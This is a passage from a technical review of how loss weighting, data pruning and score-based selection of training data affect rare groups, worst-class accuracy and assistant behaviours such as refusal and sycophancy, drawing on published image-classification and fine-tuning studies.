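Weights still affect how quickly the model approaches the widest gap, and learning is fastest when examples near the boundary get more weight. Weights also have a permanent effect when the model can't separate the training data, because they influence which mistakes it makes. Vo shows this with two interlocking crescents of points. A straight-line classifier can't separate them, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network did separate them, and it reached the same boundary under every weighting.

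*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of the worst-served group. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The paper's simplest proof is for a linear regression model with more parameters than examples. Each training step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the inputs, so the parameters can only move within the space the inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every example perfectly, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero ends at that point.

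In a demonstration on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, unweighted training, importance weighting and worst-group training all converged on the same parameters. The proof also covers very wide neural networks trained on squared error. An L2 penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

These theorems describe the end of a very long training run. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no early stopping, and that the wide networks in their proofs may not behave like ordinary ones. The first assumption is the more doubtful of the two for an assistant, because training typically stops long before the model fits every response perfectly.

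### Ways to make weights last

One solution is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss's exponential decay and use a loss that falls as 1/marginᵅ once the margin is large. Example i then contributes about wᵢ/(R · mᵢ)ᵅ. The scale R cancels in the ratio of two examples' contributions, so their relative weight matters however long training lasts.

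In two image classification tasks, Wang and colleagues' weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss, by up to 9% in test accuracy. The density ratio wasn't the best weight. In their idealised model with α = 1, the rare class needs a weight equal to the cube of the imbalance, or about 1,000 for a 10:1 imbalance. They tested only classifiers, and it is unclear whether their loss would suit a model that generates text.

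Stopping early is simpler, because it ends training while the weights still affect what the model learns. It improved both losses in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Zhai and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing comparisons on realistic tasks in which reweighting still did not significantly beat unweighted training.

A third option is to discard majority examples until the groups are equal in size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested this on two image and two text classification datasets. A group is a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, who make up 1,387 of the 162,770 faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Balancing CelebA by group leaves 5,548 faces, or 3.4% of the total. They also tested reweighting, which they did by drawing rare examples more often instead of multiplying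 their losses. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Points lost without early stopping or strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 73.5% | 9.4 |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4% | 12.0 |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 1.5 |

With careful tuning, reweighting and subsampling work about equally well. In a short training run they do nearly the same thing, because with either method the model sees all the rare examples but only some of the majority examples. Without careful tuning, reweighting loses its advantage, while subsampling keeps nearly all of it. All three methods also needed a validation set with group labels to choose the best version of the model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the version with the best average accuracy instead, reweighting by group lost 17.2 points.

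The difference grows with model size. *Thumb on the Scale* describes earlier experiments in which loss weights had less effect on larger models than on smaller ones.

*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, where there are fewer adjustable parameters than examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), making models larger increased worst-group error under reweighting and reduced it under subsampling. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a smaller model trained with reweighting, and their average errors were almost equal.

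### What this means for alignment data

Weights do change what a language model learns from demonstrations. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics demonstrations. They gave each example a fixed weight of

exp(−loss / median loss),

using the model's losses before fine-tuning. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. Compared with unweighted fine-tuning, the weighted model scored 0.8% lower on school mathematics problems but kept 5.4% more of its accuracy on tests of what it had learned in pretraining.

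Sanyal and colleagues did not measure the effect on rare groups. Their rule would probably reduce the influence of small languages and dialects, because models tend to have high losses on unfamiliar text. It might also preserve the model's existing ability in them, since it is designed to limit forgetting.

In other experiments on alignment data, weights also had an effect, though not always a useful one. In *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding weights to selected programming demonstrations raised the average test score from 48.0 to 52.3 in one setting and from 49.8 to 51.7 in another. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reports gains over selection alone in most configurations, with the largest on TydiQA, the multilingual question-answering test. A competing method that recalculated the weights each time it selected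 another example was unstable and did worse on TydiQA than selection without weights. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reweighted whole sources of demonstrations. Its weights gave two large models their lowest average perplexity on validation data but did not consistently improve their performance on other tests.

The closest evidence on rare groups comes from fine-tuning BERT as a text classifier. Idrissi and colleagues used a dataset of online comments, some toxic, grouped partly by whether a comment mentions an identity such as being Muslim or LGBT. Reweighting by group raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 72.0%, and the best run lasted about three epochs. On another dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the gain was only two points. Weights would probably also help rare groups in a short alignment run, but that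 is an inference from these results.

The effect of importance weights should last longest where examples conflict. Suppose the same prompt appears 100 times, 99 times with an answer in American English and once with an answer in Nigerian English. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The Nigerian answer's probability is 1% without weights and 34% (50/149) if it has a weight of 50, and further training doesn't remove the difference. If the prompts themselves are recognisably American or Nigerian, the model can learn to answer each in its own variety, and the weights mainly affect how soon it does so.

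### A small weight is not a zero weight

The theorems about fading weights require every weight to stay above zero. An example with a small weight still influences training, so a large enough model that trains for long enough will eventually fit it, whereas a pruned example has no influence. In Zhai and colleagues' linear model, removing an example also removes a direction in which the parameters can move, so training generally ends at different parameters. In a classifier, removing an example near the boundary can shift the boundary permanently, while removing one far from it may change nothing. Pruning can therefore be harmless when the discarded examples are redundant.

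Idrissi and colleagues compared reweighting with subsampling directly, again on text classification and not alignment data. They used both methods to balance toxic and non-toxic comments, without using identity groups. Worst-group accuracy was 67.5% with reweighting. It was 51.2% with subsampling, which discarded non-toxic comments until the two classes were equal, and this was ten points below unweighted training. They suggest that subsampling can easily miss the few examples from the worst-served group.

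In a short alignment run, a very small weight may have little more effect than a weight of zero. Over three epochs, an example with 1% of the usual weight has about 3% of the influence that an ordinary example has in one epoch. A team that wants the model to learn from down-weighted examples therefore has to give those examples enough weight to matter within the few epochs it plans to run.

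## What did data pruning do to the hardest classes in image experiments?

Pruning an example does little harm when many similar ones remain, but it can do a lot when the example was the only one of its kind. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes and its mistakes can be counted for each class. One team found that pruning barely affected the hardest classes, another that it helped them, and a third that it deleted some of them entirely from the training set. These findings differ mostly because the teams used different scores, budgets and measures of success.

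### Why a single example can matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, show many species, close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a typical training set has many subpopulations with exactly one example, which Feldman calls singletons.

If nothing else in the data reveals a singleton's label, the model has to memorise it. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised example i as

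mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i).

A value near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it trained on it.

Whether memorising an example helps on new cases depends on how common its subpopulation is in the world. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n will often appear once, and memorising that one example helps with every later case from that subpopulation. Another example that appears once may come from a subpopulation so rare that it will hardly ever come up again. One example isn't enough to tell which kind of subpopulation it came from, so a model has to memorise the useless examples to learn the useful ones.

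Feldman proves that each singleton a model gets wrong adds at least

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

to its expected error, where α is a subpopulation's frequency and the averages run over all the frequencies it might have. In words, τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Take 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A model that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a problem where the best possible error with ten classes is about 15%.

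The theorem covers any learning procedure, including one that prunes the pool and then trains on the rest. A selector that discards every singleton therefore incurs this extra error compared with the best use of the full pool. The result assumes that a model can't guess a subpopulation's label from other data. Transfer between subpopulations would reduce the extra error. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites later theory that supports Feldman's conclusion but says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features, which would increase the extra error from discarding them.

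### What happened when researchers removed the memorised images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and estimated memorisation of each image by comparing the networks trained on it with the rest. Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn and take millions of training runs for 50,000 images.

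On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, even though some were outliers or had the wrong label. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points.

They then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image made the model at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of those test images depended this heavily on only one training image. ImageNet had 1,641 pairs.

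Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images that depended on them, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images make up less than 9% of the test set but account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost.

Feldman and Zhang chose these test images because they depended on those particular training images, so a 27-point fall is not typical of rare cases. The most influential pairs of training and test images were nearly always near-duplicates or photos from the same shoot, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs were less influential than that, and most of these showed similar-looking things in unrelated photos.

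### Three results that seem to conflict

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, trained models on 80% of ImageNet and compared their accuracy in each class with that of a model trained on the full dataset. They chose which images to keep using one of three scores: Feldman and Zhang's memorisation value; EL2N, the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training; and the distance from an image to the nearest cluster of similar images. With all three scores, accuracy in most classes stayed about the same, with a very small extra loss in the classes where the full-data model was already least accurate.

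In a 2023 study, Pote and colleagues pruned data with EL2N. The weakest classes did better with 80–90% of the data kept than with the full dataset.

*DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) compared five pruning scores with random pruning. One score, Dynamic Uncertainty, ranks images by how much the model's confidence in the correct label fluctuates during training. On CIFAR-100 it had arguably the best average accuracy. Yet it pruned most heavily from the classes on which a model trained on the full data was least accurate, and it removed entire classes when only 10% of the data was kept.

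### How score, budget and metric reconcile them

EL2N and Dynamic Uncertainty can rank the same difficult image very differently. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 5% throughout training. EL2N ranks the image near the top because the error is large, but Dynamic Uncertainty ranks it near the bottom because the probability never changes. Pruning by EL2N would therefore keep a class full of such images, while pruning by Dynamic Uncertainty would remove it. Vysogorets and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their results. Most of the scores they studied pruned easy classes more heavily, but Dynamic Uncertainty pruned hard classes more heavily when they kept only a small share of the data.

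Pruning with the same score can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how much data is kept. GraNd scores an image by the length of its gradient, and EL2N approximates that length with less computation. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-100, followed by accuracy on the worst class.

| Share of data kept | Random baseline | GraNd |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0% / 35.8% | 70.0% / 35.8% |
| 80% | 68.2% / 33.0% | 69.3% / 39.0% |
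| 50% | 64.8% / 30.1% | 58.5% / 31.7% |
| 30% | 59.1% / 24.7% | 40.4% / 12.3% |

With 80% of the data kept, the worst class gains three points of accuracy, which agrees with Pote and colleagues. With 30% kept, it loses about two thirds of its accuracy and does half as well as under random pruning. The gain at 80% is weak evidence by itself because Vysogorets and colleagues set aside half of the test images for tuning. That leaves about 50 per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two points. The loss at 30% is much too large to explain by the small number of test images.

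Sorscher and colleagues offer a reason for the collapse. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that keeping the hardest examples works well when data is plentiful but badly when it is scarce, because a model with little data hasn't learned the basics that easy examples teach. They saw the same switch in a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A team with a small budget might therefore prefer easy, typical examples, but those are the least likely to include unusual cases. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, warn that a model trained on a very small set of highly typical examples can have high average accuracy despite poor accuracy on the worst-served group.

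Dynamic Uncertainty could look so good because it was judged on average accuracy. If a model scores 36% on each of five classes in CIFAR-100, removing those classes from the training data lowers its average accuracy across all 100 classes by only 1.8 points. A pruning method can make up that loss by keeping more examples from classes where more data helps.

Sorscher and colleagues also set a minimum size for each class, which the other experiments did not. Every score they tried made the class sizes more unequal, whether they kept the hard images or the easy ones, because some classes had mostly low scores and others mostly high ones. They therefore guaranteed each class at least half of the images it would have kept under equal pruning. If 80% of the data is kept, a class of 1,000 images keeps at least 400. Average results were worse without this minimum. They report using it in all their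 ImageNet experiments, presumably including the class-by-class comparison, so their reassuring result applies to mild pruning with a minimum for every class.

### A worked example with two classes

Vysogorets and colleagues use a small model to show how class sizes determine which class gets more of the errors. Each example is a single number. An easy class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a hard class has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns everything above it to the hard class. With Φ(x) again the share of a standard normal distribution below x, its error rates are

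easy class: Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

hard class: Φ(t − 1).

If the classes are equally common, average error is lowest where their two bell curves cross between the means, at t ≈ −0.17. The classifier then gets 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class wrong, an average of about 8.5%.

The threshold that makes the worse error as small as possible is the one that makes the two errors equal. Both means must then lie the same number of standard deviations from t:

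(t + 1) / 0.5 = 1 − t, which gives t = −1/3.

Each class's mean is now 4/3 of a standard deviation from the decision boundary, so each class has an error rate of 9.1%. The hard class's error falls by three points, the easy class's rises by a little over four, and the average rises by about 0.6.

Ordinary training minimises the average, so it would settle on −0.17. But changing the proportions of the training data moves the point where the average is lowest. That point satisfies

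share of easy · f_easy(t) = share of hard · f_hard(t),

where f is the height of each bell curve. At t = −1/3, both curves are at the same number of deviations from their means, but the easy curve is twice as high there because it is half as wide. The two sides balance if the training set has half as many easy examples as hard ones, which is the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.5 to 1. With 200 examples of each class and a budget of 50%, the team should keep about 67 easy examples and 133 hard ones. Training that minimises average error on this smaller set then ends up close to the fairest threshold.

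### Why random choice within a class matters

This calculation assumes that pruning shrinks each bell curve without changing its shape. That is true of random pruning, apart from sampling noise, but not of pruning by score.

Vysogorets and colleagues illustrate the difference with a selector that drops the most typical examples, those closest to their class mean. To halve the 400 examples, it has to remove everything within about 0.46 of either mean. The easy class is more tightly packed, so it loses more, leaving about 71 easy and 129 hard examples. That is very close to the ideal 67 and 133, yet the best threshold on the remaining data is still −0.17. All the discarded examples lay at least 0.54 from zero, well away from the region where the classes overlap, so any threshold in that region makes the same mistakes on the kept examples as it did before pruning.

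If the team instead keeps 71 easy and 129 hard examples at random, the best threshold moves to about −0.31 and the errors become 8.3% and 9.5%, nearly as even as they can be. A group can therefore have an ideal share of the kept data and gain nothing from it, depending on which of its examples the team keeps.

### Setting quotas by error rate

In a real network, the standard deviation of a class is hard to measure and doesn't relate neatly to accuracy. Vysogorets and colleagues use the error rate in its place. Their method, DRoP, first trains a preliminary model on all the data and measures its accuracy rₖ on held-out examples of each class k. With an overall budget d, the share of class k to keep is

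dₖ = d · (1 − rₖ) / Z,

where Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. The method then picks examples at random within each class.

Suppose two classes have 500 images each, the model classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other correctly, and the budget is 50% of the images. The error rates are 0.1 and 0.4, so Z is 0.25, and the quotas are 20% and 80%, or 100 and 400 images. At a budget of 75%, the formula gives the harder class a quota of 120%. The method then keeps all 500 of that class's images and fills the rest of the budget with 250 images from the easier class.

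Using error rates to set the class ratio is only approximately right, even in the two-class model. It gives a ratio of easy to hard examples of 4.8 to 12.1, or about 0.4, when the ideal is 0.5. This moves the threshold slightly too far, to about −0.39, and the errors become 11.1% for the easy class and 8.2% for the hard one. The highest class error still drops from 12.1% to 11.1%, but it is now in the easy class.

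The rule did well on real images. The table shows average and worst-class accuracy for three datasets when Vysogorets and colleagues kept half of the data. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | All data | Random half | Half chosen by DRoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% / 84.8% | 89.6% / 80.1% | 89.5% / 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% / 35.8% | 64.8% / 30.1% | 63.7% / 45.3% |
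| TinyImageNet | 61.6% / 17.8% | 53.6% / 10.0% | 51.3% / 20.0% |

With quotas and half the data, worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 9.5 points higher than with the full dataset, but average accuracy was 6.3 points lower. Most of that drop came from using less data, since training on a random half lowered the average by 5.2 points. The quotas lowered average accuracy by a further 1.1 points on CIFAR-100, 2.3 on TinyImageNet and almost nothing on CIFAR-10. With 30% of the data, worst-class accuracy was slightly below the full-data level on all three datasets, but still well above the random baseline.

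Random choice within classes mattered as much here as in the two-class model. Vysogorets and colleagues kept the same class quotas for CIFAR-100 but filled them with the images that GraNd scored highest instead of random ones. At a 50% budget, this lowered worst-class accuracy from 45.3% to 30.1% and average accuracy from 63.7% to 55.9%.

A reweighting method that trained on all of CIFAR-100 and weighted each class's loss by its current error rate raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points. DRoP raised it by a little less than twice as much with half the data. Loss weights may again have had less effect because the network could fit all its training examples.

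Keeping the same number of examples from every class is simpler, but it seems to work less well. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) modified three existing selection methods to keep equal numbers from each CIFAR-10 class. The modified versions did worse than the originals at every budget. Hard classes need more examples than easy ones to reach the same accuracy, but equal quotas give both the same number.

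### From labelled classes to unlabelled users

Most of these experiments used datasets in which every class has the same number of images. The hardest class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, like every other class, so a selector can favour it by discarding easier images. A rare group in alignment data, such as the Kannada speakers in Aya, may have too few examples to fill any quota. Vysogorets and colleagues also tested unequal classes, using versions of TinyImageNet whose largest class was 2, 5 or 20 times the size of the smallest. DRoP consistently beat EL2N on average and worst-class accuracy. A ratio of 20 is still small compared with the imbalance between languages in chatbot data.

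Every image also comes with a class label, which DRoP needs to measure error rates and set quotas. Software can usually tell Kannada from English, but no label marks a request as unusual, and many people who write in a dialect will appear in the data as speakers of the standard language. Feldman's subpopulations are also unlabeled, so a class can receive its full quota while random selection at a 50% budget discards about half of its singletons.

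Dharmasiri and colleagues come closer to this situation. They use ten classification datasets, two of them text, and the selector has labels for the classes but not for the groups within them. One dataset is Waterbirds, where 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The rare groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and models often misclassify them because they rely on the background. At a 10% budget, different selectors produced models with similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Random selection also hurt the worst group on Waterbirds, where its accuracy fell substantially as the subsets shrank, while average accuracy stayed high.

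Some scores identified the rare groups without any labels. Ranking images by how often the model learned and then forgot them identified the misplaced birds with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random ordering. Pruning by this score would raise the group's share of the data if it kept the high-scoring images and lower it if it kept the low-scoring ones. Scores based on an image's distance from others in a pretrained model's representation barely identified rare groups on the more realistic datasets, so they were less likely to remove one by accident. But a larger share of rare examples did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy, much as a good ratio of easy to hard examples did not move the threshold in the two-class model.

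Quotas can also work for groups that have labels. Vysogorets and colleagues applied DRoP to the four groups in Waterbirds and significantly improved worst-group accuracy. At budgets of 40% or less, average accuracy weighted by the original group sizes dropped sharply, because the method had pruned the common groups so heavily.

Pretraining is another difference, and it makes the image results look somewhat too pessimistic as a guide to assistants. Teams now apply difficulty scores to language models too, but those models are pretrained before they see alignment data, whereas most of the image networks here were trained from scratch. Sorscher and colleagues found that a network pretrained on a large image collection did at least as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. They reported only average accuracy for that test.

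Feldman and Zhang took a network already trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on subsets of the data. Just 38 images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network from scratch on each subset. The retrained layer didn't need to memorise most of the images that a new network would have. This was the best possible case, however, because the earlier training had used the same images. Pretraining could give similar protection to a language that appears often in web text, but much less to a kind of request that hardly anyone has written down.

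## What happens to an assistant when its training examples are chosen by score?

Choosing alignment data by score can preserve one of an assistant's abilities while badly damaging another. Three studies tested this on demonstrations, each using a different kind of score, and found models that performed similarly on one measure but differently on others. None measured results for rare users, such as speakers of small languages, so they offer only indirect evidence about them.

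### Hard examples against random ones

Many selection methods favour hard examples, on the theory that a model has most to learn from them. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) compares selection by five measures of difficulty with random selection. The simplest measure is perplexity. Two others require training a model on the full dataset and recording how probable it finds each correct response after every epoch. "Confidence" is the average of these probabilities, and examples with low confidence count as hard. "Variability" is their standard deviation. Variance of gradients measures how an example's gradient changes during training. Pointwise usable information compares a model trained normally with one trained on blank prompts, and an example counts as hard if its prompt adds little to the model's ability to predict the response.

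Pandia and colleagues first fine-tuned two models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, keeping between 1% and 75% of each set. Random selection was consistently competitive with the other methods and often the best. They then used 50,000 demonstrations from Tülu 3, a varied public mixture that is much closer to an assistant's training data. They left out the usable-information score for this test. The table gives results for a 1% budget, or 500 examples. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the cluster method is their own.

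| Selector | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability | 61.6 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity | 61.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Confidence | 61.7 | 45.2 | 15.7 |
| Variance of gradients | 61.0 | 45.7 | 30.5 |
| Random | 60.9 | 47.4 | 30.8 |
| Clusters | 61.6 | 48.6 | 30.5 |
| All 50,000 examples | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

MMLU scores barely changed, so a team that tested only on MMLU might have chosen selection by confidence score, which did half as well as random selection at writing programs. MMLU is multiple-choice, whereas the other two tests require the model to write a solution, so the sharp drop on BBH may partly reflect answers in the wrong form rather than lost reasoning ability.

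The collapse also happened only at the smallest budget. At 5%, choosing by variability scored 49.7 on BBH, the best of any method. HumanEval scores are noisy (random choice scored 36.5, 31.1 and 36.4 at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%), but noise of that size can't explain the gap between 6.5 and 30.8.

### Is poor coverage to blame?

Pandia and colleagues suspect that difficulty scores fail because they draw examples from only a few parts of the pool. To measure this, they represented each example by the model's internal activations and grouped similar examples into clusters. Let P(j) be the share of the pool in cluster j, Q(j) the share of the kept data, and M(j) the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

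½ Σⱼ P(j) · log[P(j)/M(j)] + ½ Σⱼ Q(j) · log[Q(j)/M(j)],

which is zero when the kept data has the same mix as the pool. On the multiple-choice data, random choice always had the lowest divergence. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ran from −0.71 to −0.90 across the six combinations of model and dataset, so less representative subsets went with less accurate models.

These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because each one combines results from subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the examples can't differ much from the full pool, and it also tends to train a better model than a 1% subset because it is larger. So the correlation could be negative even if coverage made no difference. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of causation to future work.

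Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, avoid this problem by fixing every subset at 20,000 examples. They drew 36 subsets from a pool of about 2 million instructions, varying how much of the pool's range each subset covered and how much a model could learn from each example. These two measures explained over 70% of the variation in validation loss. To broaden a subset, they started with the most common regions of the pool and added rarer ones, so the broadest subsets were the ones that included unusual requests. But the validation set was a random sample of the same pool, which favours subsets that resemble the pool, and they measured average loss.

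A low divergence is weak evidence that a rare group was kept. If a selector drops a cluster that makes up 1% of the pool and keeps everything else in proportion, the divergence is only 0.0035, out of a maximum of 0.69.

The cluster method is better evidence than the correlations because it is designed to change coverage. It divides the pool into one cluster for each example the budget allows, then picks one example at random from each cluster. With 500 clusters in a pool of 50,000, the average cluster has 100 members. An example in a cluster of 10 therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, compared with 1 in 100 in a cluster of average size. This should help a rare group whose examples are distinctive enough to form their own cluster, but it would do little for dialect speakers whose everyday questions are grouped with everyone else's in large clusters.

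The cluster method's gains over random choice were modest. It scored 1.2 points higher on BBH at a 1% budget and 2.7 higher on HumanEval at 25%, but 4.7 lower on HumanEval at 5%. On the multiple-choice data, Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one. That brought no gain and hurt accuracy at small budgets, much as filling class quotas with high-scoring images did in Vysogorets and colleagues' experiments.

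### When influence scores differ between tasks

Dai and colleagues found that influence scores differ in scale between tasks, and they also measured how this affects the trained model. They used LESS to choose examples from UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic demonstrations, using equal numbers of validation examples from each of seven tests. Influence scores were highest on average for MMLU, which has little in common with UltraInteract. When selecting 10% of the data, LESS chose more examples for their effect on MMLU than for their effect on any other test, but the resulting model scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 when examples were chosen at random.

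The differences were larger on other tests. At budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, LESS scored 2 to 3 points below random choice on BBH and 1.5 to 2.4 points above it on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. But its average over all seven tests stayed within about half a point of random choice.

Answer length seems to be part of the cause. Across six of the seven tests, shorter answers went with higher influence (a correlation of −0.77), and MMLU has the shortest answers. A rare kind of request that needs a long answer could therefore get low scores for a reason unrelated to its value. But IFEval didn't fit the pattern, and the relationship mostly disappeared within individual tests.

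Dai and colleagues' remedy, BIDS, has two steps. It first puts the scores for each validation example on a common scale,

A′ᵢⱼ = (Aᵢⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the influence of training example i on validation example j, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for j. It then adds training examples one at a time, always taking the one with the largest value of

maxⱼ (A′ᵢⱼ − average of A′ⱼ over the examples already chosen).

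For instance, the examples chosen so far might have an average influence of 1.5 on a coding question and 0.1 on a legal one. One candidate scores 2.0 on coding and 0 on law, so it exceeds the coding average by 0.5. A second scores 0.3 on coding and 1.0 on law, so it exceeds the legal average by 0.9. BIDS takes the second, whereas a selector that ranked candidates by their highest score would take the first.

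At a 10% budget, BIDS averaged 46.0, compared with 44.9 for random choice and 44.4 for LESS. It matched random choice on BBH and beat it by 5.6 points on IFEval. With normalisation but not the second step, the average was 45.6, and with neither step it was 45.0. Balancing did not always make up for the neglect of BBH, since BIDS still scored 1.5 points below random choice on that test at a 15% budget.

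### Similar task scores, different refusals

Zeng and colleagues measured both behaviour and ability. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from a pool of roughly 300,000, using the same number of tokens for every selector. The table shows averages over three runs at a 10% budget. The last column shows failures on sycophancy tests, meaning cases where the model goes along with a false premise or a leading opinion.

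| Selector | Task score | Refusal of harmful requests | Over-refusal | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Attribute matching | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

The loss and quality selectors differ by 0.8 points on tasks but by 8.2 points in how often the model refuses harmful requests. Quality selection also made over-refusal 50% more common than random selection did, adding 48 refusals per 1,000 harmless but sensitive questions, such as a nurse asking what dose of a drug is lethal. This is some of the more direct evidence on unusual requests, although Zeng and colleagues did not break the questions down by type.

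The kept data only partly explains these changes. Responses with refusal wording had an enrichment ratio of 1.47 under quality selection, which fits the rise in refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. They also had a ratio of 1.25 under loss selection, yet that model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. This may be because refusals with high loss tend to be unusual or ambiguous cases, which are poor examples for learning which requests to refuse. So we can't tell which requests a model will refuse by counting the refusals in its training data.

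Zeng and colleagues also combine eight behaviours into a single drift score, but the published values don't seem to fit its definition. With equal weights, the score is

D = √[Σⱼ (Δⱼ / σⱼ)²],

where Δⱼ is the change in behaviour j relative to random choice and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that behaviour between random-choice runs with different seeds. D can't be smaller than any single |Δⱼ|/σⱼ. Loss selection has a D of 0.42 and changed refusal of harmful requests by 4.3 points, so σ for that behaviour would have to be at least 4.3/0.42, or about 10 points. With that much seed noise, neither the 4.3-point change nor the 8.2-point gap would mean much. The same calculation for over-refusal under quality selection implies noise of at least 13 points around an average of 9.6%, which is hard to believe.

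Unequal weights could explain the mismatch, but Zeng and colleagues say the weights are meant to make safety count for more, which would raise the score. They recommend relying on the ranking of selectors, not the absolute values. That caution also applies to comparing drift at budgets of 1% and 25%. The refusal rates don't depend on the drift score, but the results table doesn't show how much they vary between seeds.

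### A selector that matches the pool

The attribute-matching selector in the table starts from ordinary quality scores and subtracts a penalty when the kept data stops resembling the pool. It looks for the set S that maximises

Σ score(x) + λ · coverage(S) − ρ · ‖a(S) − a(pool)‖².

The first sum runs over the kept examples, and a(S) lists the share of those examples that have each attribute, such as a long answer, a refusal, hedging or agreement with the user's premise. The constants λ and ρ set the weights on topic coverage and matching.

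Finding the best set would take too long, so the selector adds one example at a time. If refusals make up 10% of the pool but 15% of the responses kept so far, another refusal's score drops by 2ρ · 0.05 = 0.1ρ. If refusals make up only 5% of the kept responses, the next one's score rises by 0.1ρ. The method scored 0.2 points lower on tasks than quality selection and brought over-refusal most of the way back to the random baseline. Balancing topics alone did much less and left most of the increase in answer length.

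Zeng and colleagues' attributes don't include language or dialect. Adding them might not help much, because the penalty squares each gap. If a language that makes up 0.3% of the pool disappears, that adds 0.003² = 0.000009 to the squared distance. If the share of refusals is five percentage points too high, that adds 0.0025, about 280 times as much. Even a perfect match would only keep the language at its original share of the pool.

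### Filtering prompts by pass rate

Teams usually choose prompts for reinforcement learning by pass rate. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), training makes each attempt at a prompt more or less likely according to its advantage,

(rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

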